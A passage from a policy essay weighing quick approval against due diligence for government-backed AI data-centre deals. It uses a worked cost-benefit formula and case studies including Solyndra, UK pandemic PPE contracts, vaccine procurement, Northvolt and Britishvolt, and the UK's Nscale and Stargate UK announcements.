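Where the risk is diversion or espionage, conditions go into the export licence or an accompanying contract. Chavez proposes three layers: an agreement between governments, standard rules for approved data centres with audits and inspections, and contracts between the companies. The model for the third is Microsoft's 2024 agreement with the Emirati AI firm G42, which commits both companies to US export rules, sets up a joint compliance committee, and allows for financial penalties and arbitration in London. Under the related export licence, Microsoft runs the chips itself inside G42's buildings. When Chavez wrote, the much larger Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi had no equivalent contract.

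Chavez's most useful warning is about what he calls drift. An operator with a licence for 100,000 chips adds a few thousand more, then more cooling, then another building. Each step complies with the rules, but the site ends up far larger than the one American officials assessed. Revoking a licence is costly and happens only after the damage. Terms can also lapse, as some on chip licences have.

Review dates are a partial answer to drift, because they force officials to look at the whole site again. Growth should also trigger a review, for example whenever a site has added a fifth to its capacity. A review achieves little if the state cannot leave the deal, and an exit clause is little use to a government whose hospitals run on the supplier's servers and which has nowhere to move them. Chatham House advises middle powers that align themselves with the United States or China to write down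 mutual obligations, guarantees of access and the conditions for suspension, and to keep enough technical staff of their own to have alternatives.

Publishing the contract lets rivals, journalists and opposition politicians look for breaches that officials have missed or would rather ignore. Route Fifty's *Are tax incentives boons or boondoggles?* (2023) credits the success of California's tax incentive scheme partly to "total transparency". The British auditors recommend that the government name recipients of emergency money by default. Publication is ineffective when it comes late or leaves out important terms. The National Audit Office's *Government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that departments had been slow to publish many urgent contracts, despite guidance to do so within 90 days. One supplier's contract was awarded in June 2020 but took effect from March, so the supplier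 had worked for three months without formal terms to publish.

### When checking first pays

A rough formula shows where the third view parts from the other two. Checking first pays if

p × q × L > d × c + r × V

The left side is the expected loss that a check avoids, which is the chance that the deal is bad (p) times the share of bad deals that the check catches (q) times the loss from a bad deal (L). The right side is the expected cost of the check, which is the months of delay (d) times the monthly cost of delay (c), plus the chance that the investor leaves (r) times the deal's value to the public (V).

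The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one deal in five is bad, a bad deal costs the public £100 million, and a six-month check catches 60% of bad deals. Each month of delay costs £1 million, and the six-month delay carries a 10% chance of losing an investor whose project is worth £40 million to the public. On average, checking first avoids a loss of £12 million per deal (0.2 × 0.6 × £100 million) and costs £10 million (£6 million for the delay and £4 million for the risk of losing the investor), a net gain of £2 million.

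Now suppose the state uses milestones to hold back most of the money until the facts are known, which cuts the loss from a bad deal to £25 million. The same check then avoids an expected loss of only £3 million but still costs £10 million, so quick approval is better. With these figures, that holds whenever the state can keep its possible loss below about £83 million.

| Invented case | Checking avoids | Checking costs | Better choice |
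|---|---|---|---|
| Money paid at the start, six-month check | £12m | £10m | Check first |
| Milestones limit the loss to £25m, six-month check | £3m | £10m | Approve quickly |
| The same, but £60m of reserved grid capacity also goes to waste | £10.2m | £10m | Check first, barely |
| Milestones, one-month check that catches 40%, 2% chance of losing the investor | £2m | £1.8m | Make the short check |

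The third case matters for AI infrastructure because the state commits land and power early, and milestones on a grant do not free up an idle grid connection. A government that wants the benefit of quick approval must also attach milestones to the grid connection and the land, and take both back if the developer stalls. The last case supports the auditors' point that a quick, incomplete assessment can still be worth making. A month spent examining a company's accounts, owners and customer contracts may be worthwhile when six months of general scrutiny is not.

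Supporters of speed think that c, r and V are high and that q is low, since they doubt that long reviews catch much. Carnegie's estimate of the cost of delay works out to about $46 million a month, but most of that falls on the company, not the public. Critics think that p and L are high and suspect that r is low. Supporters of quick approval with binding conditions don't need to settle the dispute over p, because the conditions lower L by contract.

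The best evidence on r and V comes from research on American tax breaks. Bartik estimates in *What standards make sense for economic development tax incentives?* that at least 75% of the jobs that receive average-sized incentives would have come to the state anyway, either at the same firm or at another. The estimate does not cover data centres, "mega-incentives" or the effect of delay. If a similar share applied in the example, though, losing the investor would cost the public about £10 million instead of £40 million, and a check would cost £7 million instead of £10 million. Full checks would then be worth their cost when the possible loss is above about £58 million.

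The formula is most misleading when money cannot repair the harm, as with diverted chips, copied model files or a cleared habitat. No value of L properly measures such damage, and grant milestones do not reduce it. In these cases, the government has to finish the relevant checks before the irreversible step, but not necessarily before it signs the first agreement. For example, it can approve a building while it vets the operator, as long as no chips arrive until the vetting is complete.

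Dropping checks also raises p, because it attracts weaker applicants. In the milestone case, the six-month check would be worthwhile only if p exceeded two-thirds. Quick approval can therefore remain the better choice even if p rises a fair amount, provided the milestones are enforced.

Averages also leave out the risk that many projects fail together. If demand for AI computing fell sharply, a government with twenty sites would see most of its bad deals fail in the same year. The formula treats twenty separate losses of £25 million as equal to one loss of £500 million, but a finance minister would consider the single loss worse.

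### Whether governments enforce the conditions

The main objection is that governments will not enforce the conditions. By the time a company misses its target, ministers have praised it, there is a half-built site in somebody's constituency, and the company can blame any closure on the government. Ignoring the breach does no harm that voters can see. *Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers*, a survey of state subsidy programmes by Good Jobs First, an American group that tracks them, found that states often failed to act decisively against companies that broke their promises, even when they monitored those companies adequately. One in ten major programmes did not require companies to report their results at all.

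Security terms have a similar history. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign takeovers, often approves deals on conditions that it must then enforce. Before 2023 it had announced two penalties in nearly 50 years, according to Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Issued Record-Setting 4 Penalties Last Year, Opened Other Probes* (2024). The committee was responsible for nearly 230 active agreements by the end of 2022, up from about five in 2000. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *CFIUS Volume Growth Calls for Reforms*, summarising a report by federal auditors, says the committee had no documented process for agreeing on enforcement or for ending outdated terms.

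Weak enforcement strengthens the case for checking first, but quick approval can still be the better choice. Suppose that in the invented deal officials stop the payments in only half of the bad cases. The average loss rises from £25 million to £62.5 million, and checking first avoids £7.5 million at a cost of £10 million. Quick approval remains the better choice unless officials stop fewer than about 22% of bad deals. If losing the investor costs only £10 million, as Bartik's estimate might suggest, officials have to stop more than 56% for quick approval to be better. Governments with the enforcement record that Good Jobs First describes could easily fall short of that.

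Defenders of the third view can reply that enforcement depends on who has to act. A clawback requires an official to recover money from a company that would rather keep it, whereas a milestone requires the company to prove that it has earned the next payment, and the government keeps the money if nobody acts. The Energy Department cut off Fisker's loan even though the Obama administration had favoured the company and Vice President Biden had promoted its planned factory in Delaware, but it did so late and kept quiet about it for nearly eight months. NASA found it easier to drop Rocketplane Kistler because SpaceX was already working on the same job. A government can more easily drop one developer if it is backing several.

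Enforcement can also improve with staff and practice. CFIUS imposed four penalties in 2023 and five in 2024, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*. Its agencies also made 79 site visits in 2024, about one for every three agreements. Public reporting can make it harder for a government to ignore a breach. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Clawback Report*, for example, lists the state's recoveries twice a year.

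The reply does not cover cases where the government wants to release the company from its conditions, as the Commerce Department did with Intel, because the parties to a contract can always agree to change it. Outsiders know Intel's new terms because a listed American company has to disclose them. A private developer and a local council could make the same kind of change unnoticed unless the law requires them to publish amendments as well as the original contract.

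## What earlier rushed deals show

Official inquiries into several rushed programmes show, at least in part, whether an ordinary check would have caught what went wrong and how officials had handled that check. The best documented of these programmes are the US energy loans of 2009 to 2011 and Britain's pandemic purchases.

### Solyndra

Congress created the US Energy Department's loan guarantee programme for energy projects in 2005, and for years it moved slowly. Solyndra, a Californian solar panel maker, responded to a call for applications issued in August 2006 but didn't get its $535 million guarantee until September 2009.

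The rush to back Solyndra came in the last few months of the process. The stimulus law of February 2009 added money for projects that could start construction by the end of September 2011. In March the Department of Energy gave Solyndra a conditional commitment, a promise to guarantee its loan once the company met the remaining conditions. The department's own procedures called for engineering, financial, legal and marketing reviews before any such promise.

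The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Department Of Energy* (2010) that the department made at least five of its first ten commitments before outside reviewers had delivered all their final reports, including one before any report had arrived. Officials said they had fast-tracked that project because of its "strong business fundamentals", but GAO could not see how they had enough information to negotiate the terms. The Energy Department later confirmed to the Center for Public Integrity that Solyndra was among the early commitments. GAO's main complaint was about fairness, because applicants pay for the reviews and some received commitments before they were billed. It did not judge whether any of the projects was sound.

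Solyndra drew more than $500 million over two years. In September 2011 it began laying off 1,100 workers, stopped production and filed for bankruptcy. After a four-year investigation, the Energy Department's inspector general concluded in *The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015) that Solyndra had given the department inaccurate and misleading information, and that its officials had been "at best, reckless and irresponsible". The inspector general also called the department's due diligence "less than fully effective".

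The missed warnings were fairly simple, judging by Power Magazine's *OIG*, an article on the full report. In late 2008 Solyndra told the department that it had four sales contracts worth more than $1.4 billion over five years. At least one of the four customers had already told Solyndra that it would buy no more panels without a large discount. A consultant working on the loan played down a contract amendment that in effect freed a customer from its duty to buy, and later wrote that the customer still had to buy more than $300 million of panels. About a week before the loan closed, an employee in the loan office emailed two senior officials about another part of the department's forecast that rooftop solar systems would cost $2.50 a watt by 2015, compared with $3.19 for Solyndra's.

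Calling four customers or reading an amendment would not have taken months. The department had the amendment and the price forecast before or during the loan and did not act on them, so a longer review by the same people might have ended the same way. Employees told the investigators they had felt "tremendous pressure" to process applications, which they attributed to interest from the department's leaders, the administration, Congress and the applicants. This is the best evidence in the case that haste did harm. The harm came mostly from staff not following up on bad news, and the missing final reports look less important.

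Solyndra blamed a worldwide glut of panels and collapsing prices, and two other solar manufacturers had gone bankrupt a few weeks earlier. An honest company with the same product might well have failed too. But the price forecast in that email was a warning about this risk. The Justice Department reviewed the evidence and brought no charges.

### The rest of the loans

If early commitments caused Solyndra's failure, other loans that the department handled in the same way should also have failed. GAO went on to check 13 of the 16 projects that had received a commitment or a guarantee by the end of 2010. It left out the three from the 2006 call, Solyndra's among them, because the department had reviewed those under a substantially different process. In GAO's *DOE Loan Guarantees* (2012), the department had departed from its written procedures at least once on 11 of the 13:

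- In seven cases it made the commitment without a final report from an outside engineering or marketing consultant.
- In six it skipped the approval of a board of senior officials, which was supposed to let only the most promising projects through to full review.
- In two it had not finished checking whether the people behind the project owed money to the government.

For another 18 steps the paperwork was too poor for GAO to tell whether anyone had carried them out.

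Loan officials defended the missing reports as good practice, saying they preferred to commit on the basis of drafts and get the final versions just before closing so that the last decision used fresh information. They also said that every final report had arrived by then, which GAO did not verify. If so, the department postponed those checks but still finished them before it was bound, as conditions precedent are supposed to ensure. Private lenders told GAO that the department's procedures, as written, were generally at least as strict as their own.

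Corner-cutting was too common in this group to explain which loans went bad. By late 2014, borrowers had defaulted on loans for five of the 30 projects in the department's wider portfolio, which also includes loans to carmakers. Total losses reached $1.03 billion by September 2025, or 2.1% of the $49 billion paid out, according to the Department of Energy's *Portfolio* page. Solyndra accounts for about half of the losses.

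The $6.2 billion that borrowers have paid in interest, which defenders of the programme often set against those losses, doesn't subtract what the Treasury paid to borrow the money. GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* (2015) gives a fairer figure, the department's own estimate of net cost over the life of all the loans. That estimate was $2.21 billion, about half of the $4.49 billion the department had expected when it made them. All of the improvement came from the car loans, mostly because one borrower's credit rating rose. The estimated cost of the guarantee programme, where GAO had found the skipped steps, rose from $1.33 billion to $1.81 billion.

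The 2.1% loss rate also makes the lending look a little safer than it is. The Department of Energy's *Accelerating Portfolio Growth* reports the same $1.03 billion in losses at the end of fiscal year 2023, when they made up 3.1% of the money paid out. The rate has fallen because the department has lent nearly $16 billion more, and most of those loans have hardly had time to fail. Losses can take years to appear. The department's cumulative write-offs rose by $534 million in fiscal year 2017, roughly the size of the Solyndra loss and six years after the company's bankruptcy.

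The stimulus money is a better test of haste, because the authority to use it expired on 30 September 2011. In the nearly two years to July 2011, the department closed 13 guarantees worth $5.8 billion. In the last two months it closed 17 more, worth $9.3 billion, which was about eighteen times the earlier monthly rate by value. These later loans don't seem to be the worst in the portfolio, which they should be if speed alone ruins deals. Solyndra alone lost about 9% of the value of the earlier group. The largest known loss in the later group came from Crescent Dunes, a solar power station in the Nevada desert. In the fiscal year when the department settled that debt, its cumulative write-offs rose by $232 million, or 2.5% of the value of the later group.

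There are two likely reasons. The department had already given the late borrowers conditional commitments, so it was rushing to close loans to borrowers it had chosen earlier. Most of the late loans also went to power plants, which typically sell their electricity under long contracts, whereas Solyndra had to find buyers in a market where prices were collapsing. A data centre with a signed long-term customer is more like the power plants, while one whose developer hopes to find tenants later is closer to Solyndra.

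Projects that came in through private lenders moved through the programme fastest because the lenders had already done their own reviews. These projects took a median of 422 days from application to closing, compared with 1,442 days for projects from the 2006 call that got a guarantee. Delays also caused problems for applicants. More than half of those GAO interviewed for its 2010 audit said they heard little about the timing or status of their reviews, and applicants said the uncertainty made it hard to plan construction or judge how much capital they needed.

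The department neglected the work after closing. GAO later found that it made loans and disbursed funds between 2009 and 2013 without a fully developed system for monitoring the loans. Approving loans quickly with binding conditions depends on having such a system.

The same office has since gone through another rush. In December 2024 the department's inspector general urged it to stop work on new loans, citing a "significant risk of fraud, waste, and abuse", according to Energy Connects' *Biden's Green Bank Urged by Watchdog to Halt Work on Loans*. The Trump administration says its predecessor pushed out about $85 billion after the November election. In *Energy Department Reins in Over $83 Billion in Biden-Era Loans* (2026), the Department of Energy announced that it was restructuring, revising or cancelling the loans in that total. The announcement calls the loans a "Green New Scam", so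 it is poor evidence of their quality, and no one will learn whether the cancelled loans would have been repaid.

### Protective equipment in the pandemic

In the spring of 2020 the British government had to buy masks, gowns and gloves while other countries were competing for the same supplies. The law already let it award contracts without competition in cases of extreme urgency. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) covers £17.3 billion of new contracts up to the end of July. Departments awarded £10.5 billion of this without competition and less than £0.2 billion through competitive bidding. The rest went through existing framework agreements, whose suppliers had competed for a place earlier.

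Officials replaced some checks and postponed others. The Cabinet Office normally approves every contract above £10 million, but it waived this requirement for protective equipment, and a special board cleared contracts above £5 million instead. The buying team compared each price with those of the previous two weeks. Its eight-stage process for assessing offers included a check of the supplier's finances, but the team awarded contracts worth £1.5 billion to 71 suppliers before it had standardised that check.

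The rushed contracts seemed at first to have worked. The health department told the auditors in 2020 that 62 of the 71 contracts had been delivered and three cancelled, and that only 0.5% of all the equipment it had received had failed. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of PPE contracts* reports that by 2022 the department was storing 3.6 billion items that it considered unsuitable for front-line use, 11% of everything it had received. The two percentages measure different things, but the gap is a reason not to count a deal as a success as soon as the goods, or the buildings, have arrived.

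The best-known part of the programme was the high-priority lane, which handled offers passed on by ministers' offices, MPs, peers and senior health staff. Of 493 suppliers in this lane, 47 won contracts (9.5%), against 104 of 14,892 in the ordinary lane (0.7%). The buying team thought these leads were more credible, but just over half (53%) of the 51 suppliers who eventually won contracts through the lane delivered some equipment that was unsuitable for the front line. About 40% of their 115 contracts predated the due diligence checks that officials introduced in May 2020, according to Civil Service World's *DHSC may not achieve value for money on 176 PPE contracts*. These figures alone cannot show that favoured suppliers were worse than the others, since the 53% includes any supplier that delivered even one unsuitable batch.

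The High Court ruled on the lane in January 2022, in a case brought by the Good Law Project and the doctors' group EveryDoctor over contracts with two suppliers, PestFix and Ayanda. Mrs Justice O'Farrell accepted that the emergency justified buying without competition, but held that the lane had breached the duty to treat suppliers equally because officials had given offers priority with no objective reason. She also found it highly likely that the two companies would have won contracts anyway, and granted no formal remedy.

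The best-known case is PPE Medpro, which the Conservative peer Baroness Mone referred to the UK government's high-priority lane for PPE offers. According to a UK Parliament committee document, the company was formed on 12 May 2020 and won an £81 million contract for masks on 12 June and a £122 million contract for sterile gowns on 26 June. In October 2025 Mrs Justice Cockerill ruled in the High Court that the gowns breached the contract because the company could not show that they had gone through a validated sterilisation process. She ordered PPE Medpro to repay about £122 million. The company had gone into administration the day before the ruling.

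PPE Medpro won both its contracts after the new due diligence process had come in, so it is not quite the example of dropped checks that critics often make it. A check on the company's finances could hardly have missed that it was a month old. More likely, officials had the information and signed anyway, as the US Department of Energy did with Solyndra. Government internal auditors reviewed six other contracts that had attracted press attention and found gaps in the records of why suppliers with low due diligence ratings had won them. The Covid Inquiry has written a chapter on PPE Medpro but is withholding it during a criminal investigation, as it explains in *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026).

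The Inquiry published the rest of its findings on procurement in July 2026. It found that nearly two-thirds of the £14.9 billion spent on protective equipment was wasted, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. Bad suppliers cannot account for most of that waste if only 11% of the items were unsuitable. The National Audit Office's *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes how the government paid very high prices at the top of the market. The government also ordered so much that about 1.5 billion items expired in storage. It made 298 advance payments, worth £2.5 billion, 52 of them after its own counter-fraud experts had advised against the practice. By 2022 only £19 million of this was still at risk of buying nothing. So the classic danger of rushed purchasing, that a supplier takes the money and disappears, turned out to be small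 compared with the cost of buying too much at too high a price.

A slower process would not have been better in April 2020, when front-line staff were reporting shortages. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry blames a poor stockpile and untested emergency plans, which left officials to invent a buying system within days. It recommends keeping a pool of officials trained in emergency procurement, with annual refresher courses. The Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, also found in her statement on the *Module 5 Report* that the failures had undermined public confidence.

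### Vaccines

The same governments bought vaccines in the same months, at least as quickly and with much better results. Developers normally run three phases of trials one after another and build up production only once they know the product works. Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that began in May 2020, paid companies to overlap these steps. GAO's 2021 audit of the programme describes firms that combined trial phases or ran them concurrently, and started large-scale manufacturing before the trials ended. If a vaccine failed, the government would have paid for doses it had to throw away.

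Britain's Vaccine Taskforce also committed money before it knew whether the vaccines would work. In December 2020 the National Audit Office reported that the taskforce had contracts for five vaccines with an expected cost of £2.9 billion, of which the government had committed roughly £900 million in advance with no refund if the vaccine failed. The British medicines regulator reviewed trial data as they came in instead of waiting for a complete file.

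Neither country dropped the large final trial. In October 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration said it expected at least half of the participants to have been followed for two months after their last dose before it would consider an emergency authorisation. The White House had resisted this rule, which made approval before the November election very unlikely, but the agency kept it.

Two of the six vaccines that Warp Speed backed, from AstraZeneca and from Sanofi with GSK, were never authorised in the United States. The worst waste was at a Baltimore plant where a contractor, Emergent BioSolutions, made vaccine for other companies. Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that poor quality control there had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of material. Government inspectors had warned about the plant's quality control and staffing in mid-2020, but the programme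 used it anyway because it needed the capacity. This looks a lot like Solyndra, where officials also went ahead after a check had found problems. This time there was a further check before the vaccine reached the public, and the regulator stopped production in April 2021.

Overlapping worked for vaccines partly because the government knew in advance the most it could lose on each candidate, and because someone outside the buying team decided whether the product was good enough. It also helped that most sellers were large drug companies with a record to examine. Still, two months of follow-up left a gap, and trials with tens of thousands of participants are too small to reveal harms as rare as the blood clots later linked to AstraZeneca's vaccine. Regulators found those only by monitoring people after approval.

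### Northvolt and Britishvolt

Battery factories are a closer comparison to data centres than gowns or vaccines are, because governments courted the companies with public money and ministers feared that a rival country would get the plant. Northvolt, a Swedish start-up, was Europe's main hope for making its own electric car batteries. In 2023 the German government had its state bank, KfW, buy a €600 million convertible bond, a loan that can turn into shares, to support a Northvolt factory near Heide in northern Germany. Northvolt went bankrupt in Sweden in March 2025. Germany's federal audit office later criticised the economy ministry for not examining the risk of failure closely enough before committing the money.

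Northvolt's first factory, in northern Sweden, was producing only a small fraction of its planned output in 2023, and BMW cancelled a €2 billion order the following year. An engineer's visit or a question to customers would have revealed the production problems. But Volkswagen and Goldman Sachs also invested and lost large sums, though as private investors they had every reason to be careful. That weakens the argument that a government in less of a hurry would have avoided the same mistake.

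Quebec had courted Northvolt too, and announced a factory near Montreal in September 2023. Earlier that year, the province had set an output threshold above which the project would have needed full public hearings, and the planned factory fell just under it. Critics objected strongly. But hearings on wetlands and traffic would not have revealed that the Swedish parent was running out of money, so avoiding them had little to do with the failure that followed. The provincial government says it lost the C$270 million it had invested in the parent company. It had also lent C$240 million to buy the site, secured by the land, which it could still sell.

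Britain's equivalent was Britishvolt, a start-up with no factory and little revenue that planned a plant at Cambois in Northumberland. In January 2022, after whatever due diligence it had done, the government offered the company about £100 million, and ministers praised it warmly. That autumn Britishvolt was short of cash and asked for £30 million early. The government refused because the company had not reached the construction milestones attached to the grant. Britishvolt collapsed in January 2023 without receiving any of the money.

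The German and British governments each backed a weak company, and Britain's was probably the weaker of the two. British taxpayers lost less because of the terms of payment. But the British plan tied up a large site with good access to power for several years. The American investment firm Blackstone later bought the land for data centres, and it is now part of the North East growth zone.

### Why failures mislead

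Somebody had a reason to investigate each of these cases. The National Audit Office, for example, chose 20 pandemic contracts to examine because risks were apparent, often from press reports, and warned against extrapolating from them to government procurement as a whole.

Audits can make rushed deals look much riskier than they are if auditors mostly investigate failures. Suppose a government signs 100 rushed deals and 100 careful ones, and 10 of each fail, so haste makes no difference to the failure rate. Auditors investigate every failure but only one success in ten. Their files will then cover 19 rushed deals, of which 10 failed. Anyone who reads only those files will conclude that more than half of rushed deals fail, when the true rate is 10 percent.

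Auditors who investigate a failed deal usually find skipped steps, but that doesn't show that haste caused the failure. GAO found skipped steps on 11 of 13 energy loans, most of which did not fail. Officials also sometimes hurry the deals that look safest, as the Energy Department said it had done with the project that got its commitment before any reports arrived. If they judge well, fast deals will do better than slow ones because they were safer to begin with. Audits also miss good projects whose applicants gave up waiting. Applicants withdrew 113 of the 460 applications to the loan guarantee programme, some because the project faced too many hurdles and others because they had switched to a different scheme.

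The best way round this is to look at every project of a given kind, good and bad, and compare the hurried ones with the rest. Liebman and Mahoney (2017) did so for US federal contracts in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* Most federal agencies lose any money they have not committed by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year, so they have a strong reason to spend it in a hurry. Liebman and Mahoney found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week before it.

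To see whether the late spending was worse, they used a public database of government ratings for major information technology projects, based on cost, schedule and the judgement of the agency's chief information officer. They had ratings for 686 projects, worth about $130 billion. Projects that began in the last week of the year had between 2.2 and 5.6 times higher odds of a lower rating than those begun earlier in the year, depending on the method. Odds differ from probabilities, so if one in five ordinary projects gets a poor rating, these figures imply that between 35% and 58% of last-week projects would.

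This effect is large, and it does not come from hand-picking failed projects. Liebman and Mahoney also compared other agencies with the Justice Department, which can carry unspent money over into the next year for information technology. The department had a smaller rush in September, and its year-end projects got better ratings than those of other agencies. That makes it less likely that something else about September, such as a seasonal change in what agencies buy, explains the result.

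The study is weaker evidence on which checks matter. A project that starts in the last week may do badly because officials wrote the contract carelessly, or because it was a low priority that they bought only to use up money. More due diligence would help with careless contracts, but the only remedy for a project that nobody much wanted is to turn it down. Computer systems for federal agencies also differ greatly from a 500 MW data centre that a private company mostly pays for, where investors have their own reasons to check the project before they sign, although Northvolt went bankrupt despite having private investors.

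A government that wants a deal to announce at a summit or state visit faces pressure similar to that on a US agency in late September, as the fiscal year ends. The date is set first, and officials then look for a deal to fit it. The energy loans of August and September 2011 had a stricter deadline than most, but they performed reasonably well because the department had picked the borrowers months earlier. So for the AI deals of 2025 and 2026, it matters what governments knew about their partners before they set the date.

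## Were the companies and their investment promises checked?

The UK government has not published what it knew about its AI partners before it announced their investments. In 2025 DSIT announced that Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centres and rents out the computing power, would invest $2.5 billion in the country. In March 2026 an MP asked what due diligence DSIT had done before the announcement. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that a project's commercial plans were for "the lead private sector investor to confirm", according to Parallel Parliament's *Nscale* (2026), which republishes the exchange from parliamentary records.

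Another question on the same day was whether DSIT audits the private commitments in its press announcements. In a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan did not answer yes or no, but said that firms had "pledged to invest" £100 billion in British AI, by the government's figure, and called the pledges a sign of international confidence. Elsewhere, the government has said more bluntly that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments".

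The £100 billion is a sum of companies' own promises. Journalists, campaigners and MPs have done most of the visible checking by visiting sites, reading official records and making freedom of information requests, though officials may also have made enquiries in private.

### CoreWeave's two data centres

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, promised in 2024 to invest £1 billion in Britain, including "two new data centres". That phrase can mean new buildings with their own power supply, or racks of chips in halls that CoreWeave rents. A new building adds to the country's capacity, but renting a hall may only move existing capacity to a new tenant, though usually with better chips.

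In Parallel Parliament's *CoreWeave* (2026), an MP asked whether the money was for construction, equipment or leased space in existing buildings. Narayan answered that the government does not publish commercially sensitive details of how companies structure their investments, and that such decisions were for the company. Narayan added that the government works closely with companies to make sure they deliver what they announce.

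Commercial sensitivity is a fair reason to withhold a rent or the price of a chip order, but a poor reason to withhold whether a building is new, because planning registers are public and anyone can buy a copy of a land title for a few pounds. The £1 billion investment could be real even if the building is not new, because computing equipment makes up most of the cost of an AI data centre.

### Nscale and the Loughton site

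Nscale's promise to invest $2.5 billion included a specific site. In January 2025 the government said the company had signed a contract to build the country's largest "sovereign" AI data centre at Loughton in Essex by 2026. When an MP later asked whether a formal contract existed, Narayan again referred the question to the investor, in a reply also reproduced on Parallel Parliament.

Nscale had little history for officials to examine. Computer Weekly traces it to Arkon Energy, a data centre business that tried in February 2024 to list on the Amsterdam stock exchange by merging with a shell company. Nscale split from Arkon during the talks, which ended without a deal in November 2024, two months before the government's announcement.

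A cautious official might have rejected Nscale on that record, perhaps wrongly. By November 2026 it had contracts worth $103.4 billion with Microsoft and Anthropic, according to Rijo (2026), in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, and was preparing to list its shares in New York. Its filing for the listing also shows a loss of $1.02 billion in six months and no committed financing for a $44.6 billion project for Anthropic. Dina (2026), in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*, quotes the company's warning that it "will require additional capital". Companies that build AI data centres at this pace usually borrow heavily, so none of this shows that Nscale will fail, but it does show how much its British plans depend on investors continuing to lend.

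The Loughton site had a more basic problem than Nscale's accounts. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, recalls that journalists found a scaffolding yard there and no evidence of construction. That alone proves little, since a site can look idle while its owner waits for planning permission. Nscale did get permission, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*. But Pratty (2026), in *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays*, reports that by July 2026 the company had learned its 90 MW grid connection would miss the opening date, which had already slipped to 2027. Nscale began talking to Bloom Energy, a Californian firm, about natural gas fuel cells.

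In October Microsoft confirmed that it had pulled out. It had been the site's anchor tenant, the customer whose contract makes a project possible to finance, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026). British media reported that grid officials had told Nscale not to expect power until the 2030s.

In BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026), Microsoft said its decision to pull out concerned a single site and that it remained committed to its partnership with Nscale. Nscale said it remained committed to Loughton and to Britain and was exploring other power sources. It also said an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" did not affect its other contracts. A person familiar with the deals said Loughton was only a small part of them.

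These answers are reasonable for investors in either company. They help the government less, because it had presented this one site as a national asset. A dated letter from the network operator would have shown in January 2025 whether the plan could work, or at least when. Growth zone applicants must supply such a letter or an off-grid plan, but Nscale did not have to because Loughton was far too small to be a zone. The outlook for the grid may have worsened after the announcement, but shortages around London were already publicly known because they had held up housing.

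EuropeanPowell notes that DSIT's former director of AI opportunities became chief strategy officer of Nscale's British arm in June 2025. DSIT published the official advice on the appointment, and nothing suggests that the move affected any decision. The appointment is still a good reason for the department to keep a written record of how it assessed Nscale.

### Stargate UK

Three months later, the government announced a second, more prominent project with Nscale, timed for President Trump's state visit in September 2025. The project, Stargate UK, was a partnership between Nscale, Nvidia and OpenAI. According to DSIT's press release, *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* (2025), OpenAI would take up to 8,000 GPUs early in 2026 and might later expand to about 31,000. Some of the GPUs would go to Cobalt Park near Newcastle, part of the new North East growth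 zone.

OpenAI paused the project in April 2026 and blamed regulation and energy costs. In July the *Guardian* reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited the Cobalt Park site before the announcement. The fullest description of the evidence outside the newspaper itself comes from the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), which retold the investigation in detail:

- Records released under freedom of information law contained no meeting between the local authority in North Tyneside and either OpenAI or Nscale.
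- Nvidia alone had been in touch with the regional authority that coordinates the site, and only in February 2026, five months after the launch.
- Several people familiar with the preparations said that the government had hurriedly brought Nscale and OpenAI together just before the visit. One said that it needed a big announcement, and another that Nscale was caught off guard and that the project was never likely to happen.

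The records are better evidence than the interviews. Unnamed people close to a failed project have reasons to blame somebody else, and the claim that ministers pushed an unprepared company into a deal suits the company. The records also have a gap, because a council would not necessarily know about a visit that a company arranged with the site's owner. Nscale said its chief commercial officer had been to North Tyneside, but not whether the trip included a meeting with officials. OpenAI did not say whether it had visited. It repeated an earlier statement that it was optimistic about AI in Britain, was still evaluating Stargate UK, and would proceed when regulation and energy costs supported a long-term investment.

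Whether OpenAI went to Newcastle also matters less than the headlines suggest, because OpenAI was going to rent computing power, and customers often do that without seeing the building. The company that had to install thousands of chips there had far more need to inspect the power and cooling, and the government had more need to know whether OpenAI had signed anything.

When asked in April 2026 what the pause meant for the region, the UK government replied that neither energy prices nor regulation had changed since the launch. It added that the owners of Cobalt Park were talking to several other possible customers, and that the zones did not depend on any single investor. If prices and regulation had not changed, the costs that put OpenAI off in April 2026 already existed in September 2025, and a direct question about them before the state visit might have exposed the problem. OpenAI may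 have been hoping that Britain would lower its prices or change its rules, but in that case the investment was conditional and the announcement should have made that clear.

OpenAI's wording suggests the project is paused, but an AFP report that BNN Bloomberg carried in October describes a withdrawal. An MP asked in April whether Nscale would still invest in the zone, and the UK government replied that its discussions with companies were commercially sensitive.

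### The £20 billion and the jobs

The same press release valued the North East zone at up to £30 billion. Of this, £20 billion was DSIT's estimate of the cost of using the site's electricity supply. The release called this £20 billion "potential" and said it would come from future partners. It described the remaining £10 billion as "already committed" by Blackstone, but quoted Blackstone's European chairman calling it "projected investment".

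DSIT's method seems to have been a reasonable way to estimate the cost of filling the zone with buildings and chips. The zone is supposed to reach 1.1 GW within six years, so £30 billion works out at about £27 million per megawatt. Loughton's £2 billion for 90 MW is about £22 million per megawatt. But this rough estimate isn't evidence that anyone intends to pay that much.

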